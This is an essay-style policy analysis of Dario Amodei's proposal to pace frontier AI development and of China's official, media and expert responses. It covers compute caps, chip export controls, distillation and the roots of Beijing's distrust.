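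Amodei's plan goes further than conduct rules but stops short of a freeze, since it doesn't cap compute. A bill from U.S. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

The China part of Amodei's plan is about denying the country technology. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Amodei promises that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. In November he rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

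### How China answered

The Foreign Ministry replied within days of the September essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for an open, inclusive and constructive approach to AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Attacks Calls to Slow Down AI*. The ministry's sharpest words, as quoted by NDTV Profit, were that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Faisal writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as a way to preserve American supremacy, but this goes beyond the words NDTV Profit quotes. The ministry could have ruled out any slowdown more plainly, so it may not have meant to.

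Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, made the accusation of containment in an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that the editorial also accuses Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", and argues that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. That last argument supports joint limits, provided China helps write them.

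Two days later the newspaper extended the accusation to Amodei's opponents. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Chinese experts who believe that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop both want to contain China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had just opposed a moratorium, saying it would give China the advantage. If the experts would call any American policy containment, the accusation is weak evidence of how much a particular limit would burden China.

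The most detailed answers came on 2 December at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which the South China Morning Post covered and both Kanchwala and Faisal summarise. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold it back over one concern or another. He said they should instead make systems trustworthy, and restrict only those that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

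Gao's rule would leave almost every application unrestricted, but it would be hard to apply. A developer trains a general model without knowing everything it will be able to do, and so has no clear design limit to compare it with. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who moderated the panel, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If he is right, a regulator who waits for evidence that a system is dangerous may get it too late, which is the usual argument for limiting compute instead.

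Gong Ke told the forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He offered civil aviation as a model, since strict safety rules have not prevented innovation there, and called for mandatory incident reports. But a regulator must certify an airliner before its maker can sell it, so Gong's comparison supports something like Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

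In other statements, Chinese officials and scientists have taken the danger seriously. In June 2026 the premier, Li Qiang, warned that the risk of losing control of technology was growing and that the consequences could be serious if governance did not keep pace, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, also joined the call from the 2024 International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing for a red line against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Gao's restriction on systems that rewrite their own goals is similar. The scientists could not commit their government, and signing required little of them. But Western researchers signed too, so support for the idea does not depend on an American company.

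### Whether a common limit would keep China behind

A cap on training compute set at the American level would leave China room to grow. The largest known American run is 25 times the size of the largest Chinese ones, so Chinese runs would reach the cap in two years if they grew fivefold a year. Training at that level within three months would take 130,000 H100s, or about a fifteenth of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. Export controls would make it harder to gather that many good training chips in one place, but probably not impossible.

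Chip controls would keep China behind in another way, because they limit how much it can use the models it has. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If the two countries had equally good models and the same number of tasks, Americans could use 16 times as much inference on each. By Ord's rule of thumb, the benefit would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by

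16^0.7 ≈ 7

Seven is probably too high for many tasks, since extra inference helps less and less. But the Americans could instead serve 16 times as many users at the same quality, and a state focused on applications would mind that more than having a slightly worse model.

Chinese chips may not close the gap soon. The Decoder reports that an Anthropic policy paper cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in the figure because the company argues for the controls that would keep Huawei behind.

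If a package combined a freeze with chip controls, the controls would hurt China most. China could accept the cap with little harm to AI Plus, and the limit on automated research would at first restrict American laboratories more than Chinese ones. But the controls would leave ministries and factories competing for too few chips. Beijing would do much better under a bargain in which it accepted the freeze and Washington sold it chips for declared, inspected data centres.

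Amodei has plausible reasons for opposing such sales. Chips that serve factories can also train a model above the cap. Inspectors might prevent that while the agreement lasted, but if it collapsed, China would resume competing with far more hardware than it has now.

Washington may also think it can slow down without Beijing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. The article calls this following "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. It includes distillation and copying methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese laboratories would go about six months without new American models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits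 on American compute or automated research would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

Scher and colleagues are less optimistic, and think a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused alone. Both estimates could be right. Chinese laboratories could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up, but to go further they would have to make more of the discoveries themselves.

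If ChinaTalk is right, an American slowdown would delay better models for Chinese hospitals and factories even if China refused to join it, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Signing would then add less delay than Beijing might suppose. But Washington would also need Beijing's signature less, and so would have less reason to offer chips for it.

### High cost or distrust

Apart from Gao's general defence of development, Beijing's objections mostly concern motives. The Foreign Ministry complained of confrontation, Global Times of containment and Gong of vested interests. None of the objections above identifies a use in a hospital or factory that a slowdown would prevent. If Beijing had refused because China would lose too much under the terms, one would expect it to have said what those losses were.

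Beijing has good grounds for suspicion. Anthropic published a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that urges democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". US restrictions on China have also moved faster than restraint at home. The US Commerce Department's November rules on rented computing power met one of Amodei's requests, while his proposed slowdown was still an outline for possible legislation at the end of that month. An official in Beijing could easily see a pattern in this, though the department may have had entirely separate reasons for its rules.

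Critics outside China share this distrust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. He questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and that its safety standards are still woefully inadequate.

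Beijing may care less about who proposes a deal than about its own rank. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. That threat can work only if Beijing can avoid the throttling by agreeing, whereas Amodei presents chip controls as part of the plan itself.

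Cold War history may add to the worry about rank. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers took to build nuclear cooperation after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark from an unnamed person, but someone who thinks that way would distrust an arms agreement even if its terms were equal.

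In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, a former State Department arms-control specialist sees little willingness in Beijing to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety. If he is right, finding a better proposer or softening the terms would achieve little, and only inspections or pressure would help.

These explanations are hard to separate because nobody has yet offered Beijing a deal. Amodei addressed his essay mainly to American companies and Washington. The day after it appeared, Trump dismissed the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Since Trump had also rejected the plan, Beijing gave up nothing by turning it down.

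Keeping the terms the same and changing who offers them would be more informative. A United Nations panel that includes Chinese scientists could propose the freeze, with equal inspections and access to chips for civilian data centres. If Beijing still refused, distrust of American companies would explain little of the refusal. The more likely reasons would be what China would have to give up under the terms or an ambition to lead. If Beijing accepted with the chips but refused without them, its main concern would be that it trails the United States.

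On present evidence, Beijing's refusals seem to stem more from distrust and concern about rank than from the burden of conduct rules or a freeze. The accusation of containment hardly fits the full halt, since Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up the American lead and propose that China share control of the treaty's council. But the halt's research ban would hurt Chinese companies so much that Beijing could reasonably refuse it even from a proposer it trusted.
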